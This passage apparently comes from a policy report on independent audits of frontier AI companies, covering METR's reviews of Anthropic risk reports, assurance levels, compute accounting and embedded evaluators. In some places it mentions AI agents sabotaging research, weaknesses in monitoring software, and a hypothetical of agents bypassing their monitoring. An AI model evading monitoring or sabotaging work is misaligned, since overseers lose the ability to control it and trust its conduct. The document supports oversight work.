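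METR couldn't tell whether the follow-up had cleared up a misunderstanding or pressed people to give the expected answer. Even a result with no positive answers would have been weak evidence. If the 16 had been a random sample, that result would still be consistent with up to 17% of the staff disagreeing, by the same arithmetic as for safety tests with no failures. An auditor needed no special access to raise the problem, because Anthropic had published both documents. A developer that published only one would have been harder to question.

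METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had again relied partly on a survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen nothing else. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) takes Anthropic's planned changes to the report into account, but still finds that the conclusion lacks adequate support.

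| Review | Non-public material | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, test samples, written answers, staff calls and interviews | Agreed, with 9 minor and 3 significant issues |
| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal review, more than two dozen answers | Agreed, but was uncertain about one of four supporting claims |
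| May 2026: automated research | Some new material, and some from an earlier review | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

The reviews became more critical even though METR kept agreeing with the main conclusions. The claim "Our model isn't capable enough to do this" was easier to support for Opus 4 than for a model that could do much longer tasks, so the increased criticism doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic became careless.

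The May review also shows why an auditor needs to report separately on whether a claim is true and whether the developer has shown it to be true. A developer can reach the right conclusion from bad evidence, and next year the same method may give the wrong one. Illinois's law doesn't clearly require auditors to make this distinction. Its ban on materially false statements doesn't cover a true statement based on a badly counted survey.

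Anthropic also had a lot of power over these reviews. In March it could have vetoed publication. It didn't, and METR changed the wording of only one minor point to protect confidential information. METR wants future publication reviews to cover only redactions. Anthropic could also choose not to have a report reviewed. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review. The trust hadn't requested one for the August 2026 risk report, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which recommends doing so next time.

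### How far an auditor has to trust the company

Readers of a favourable report need to know how much of it the auditor checked and how much she accepted from the company without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels as a way to state this.

| Level | How the auditor uses the company's statements | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Takes them largely at face value | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
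| 2: moderate | Uses them as a guide, but relies mainly on direct evidence | Problems in areas she didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Verifies everything important herself | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Assumes the company may be trying to deceive her | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

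A developer might claim that its latest model failed every attempt at a simulated cyberattack. At the first level, the auditor would spend a few weeks running some simulated attacks of her own through the model's ordinary interface, and would take the company's word that she had the right model. At the second, she would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read its logs and confirm that the model she tested is the one customers use. This should reveal whether the developer had reported only its best results, at least in the areas she sampled.

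At the third level, she would also have to rule out a more capable model that nobody had told her about. One way is to account for all of the company's computing power. Suppose it has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could perform at most:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations

Training a frontier model, as Illinois and California define one, takes more than 10²⁶ operations, or about 13% of what the company's chips could have done. If the company's records explain only 80% of that capacity, the other 20% would be enough to train an undisclosed frontier model. To rule that out, the auditor would need records that cover nearly every chip and that the company couldn't easily fake.

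The fourth level adds protection against a company that does fake them, for example by checking the hardware for tampering, making unannounced inspections, and having several independent teams repeat each other's work. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the third level was at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible. Accounting for computing power reliably is technically hard, and companies won't give outsiders deep access to their most valuable models without a safe way to do it. One tool that lets an auditor test a model while keeping each side's secrets from the other has had trials with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in real use. Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might become possible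 in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they were uncertain about these dates.

Illinois's law doesn't specify a level. Its rules on access would allow an audit at roughly the second level, but an auditor might also satisfy the law by reading the required documents, interviewing a few managers and signing off. The law couldn't easily produce a third-level audit, because Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay for audits at that level.

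The penalties also do little to encourage an expensive audit. A large developer that skips its first audit faces a fine of at most $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues think a second-level audit would cost. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each. Bad publicity would probably worry the developer more than either fine.

### What audit reports leave out

An audit report may not give readers enough information to judge how thorough the audit was. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Audit Cards* that most of the evaluation reports they examined omitted important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. They propose a standard card that would state who the auditors were, what they examined, how they examined it, what access they had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the results.

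Illinois will require most of this. Its list leaves out what the auditor asked for and didn't get, and how the report changed after the developer saw a draft. Readers would want to know both.

METR's reviews show why the drafts matter. An earlier version of its first review raised 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, compared with 9 and 3 in the published version. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, which is good for safety, but a reader who saw only the final version would think Anthropic's original work was better than it was. METR disclosed the counts, and in 2026 it published its reviews of both the original and revised reports, though an auditor in Illinois could keep the first draft private.

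METR also commented on Anthropic's redactions and found them reasonable on balance. Illinois requires the developer to describe and justify its own redactions to the audit report, but doesn't ask the auditor whether they hide anything that would change a reader's mind. The auditor has read both versions, so a sentence from her on this would help.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An evaluator with standing access might not need to wait for the company to make a claim. She could watch staff test a model, notice that an alarm keeps going off, and ask why.

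METR (2026) describes a small precedent in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher found weaknesses, although METR concluded that they would be very hard for current models to exploit. Testing the software directly gave METR better evidence of how well the monitoring worked than a sentence in a risk report would have.

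METR has also assessed companies without starting from their conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR then made its own assessment of the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the companies. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control over the public report. This is a clear improvement on the March review, over which Anthropic had a veto.

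So deep access lets an outsider do more without a prior claim, especially when she can test or observe something directly, such as whether an agent can disable its monitoring. It is less useful for establishing that she knows about every incident. Four months without seeing an agent misbehave wouldn't show that none did so last year, so she would still need the company's own list of incidents, which she could check for gaps.

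Auditors use claims in this way even at the higher assurance levels. At the third level, the auditor can examine anything she likes, yet Brundage and colleagues still expect her to start with a safety case from the company and verify every important part of it. She tests the company's statements rather than relying on them as evidence. Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI follows the same pattern, starting from four stated claims about whether the models work against their developers.

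The public also needs something to compare with the evaluator's findings. Suppose she reports that agents at one company bypassed their monitoring three times in a month. If the company had promised that this would never happen without an alert, and no alert went off, customers would know that it had broken its promise. If it had promised nothing, they would have to decide for themselves whether three was a lot, and most of them don't know what is normal at an AI company.
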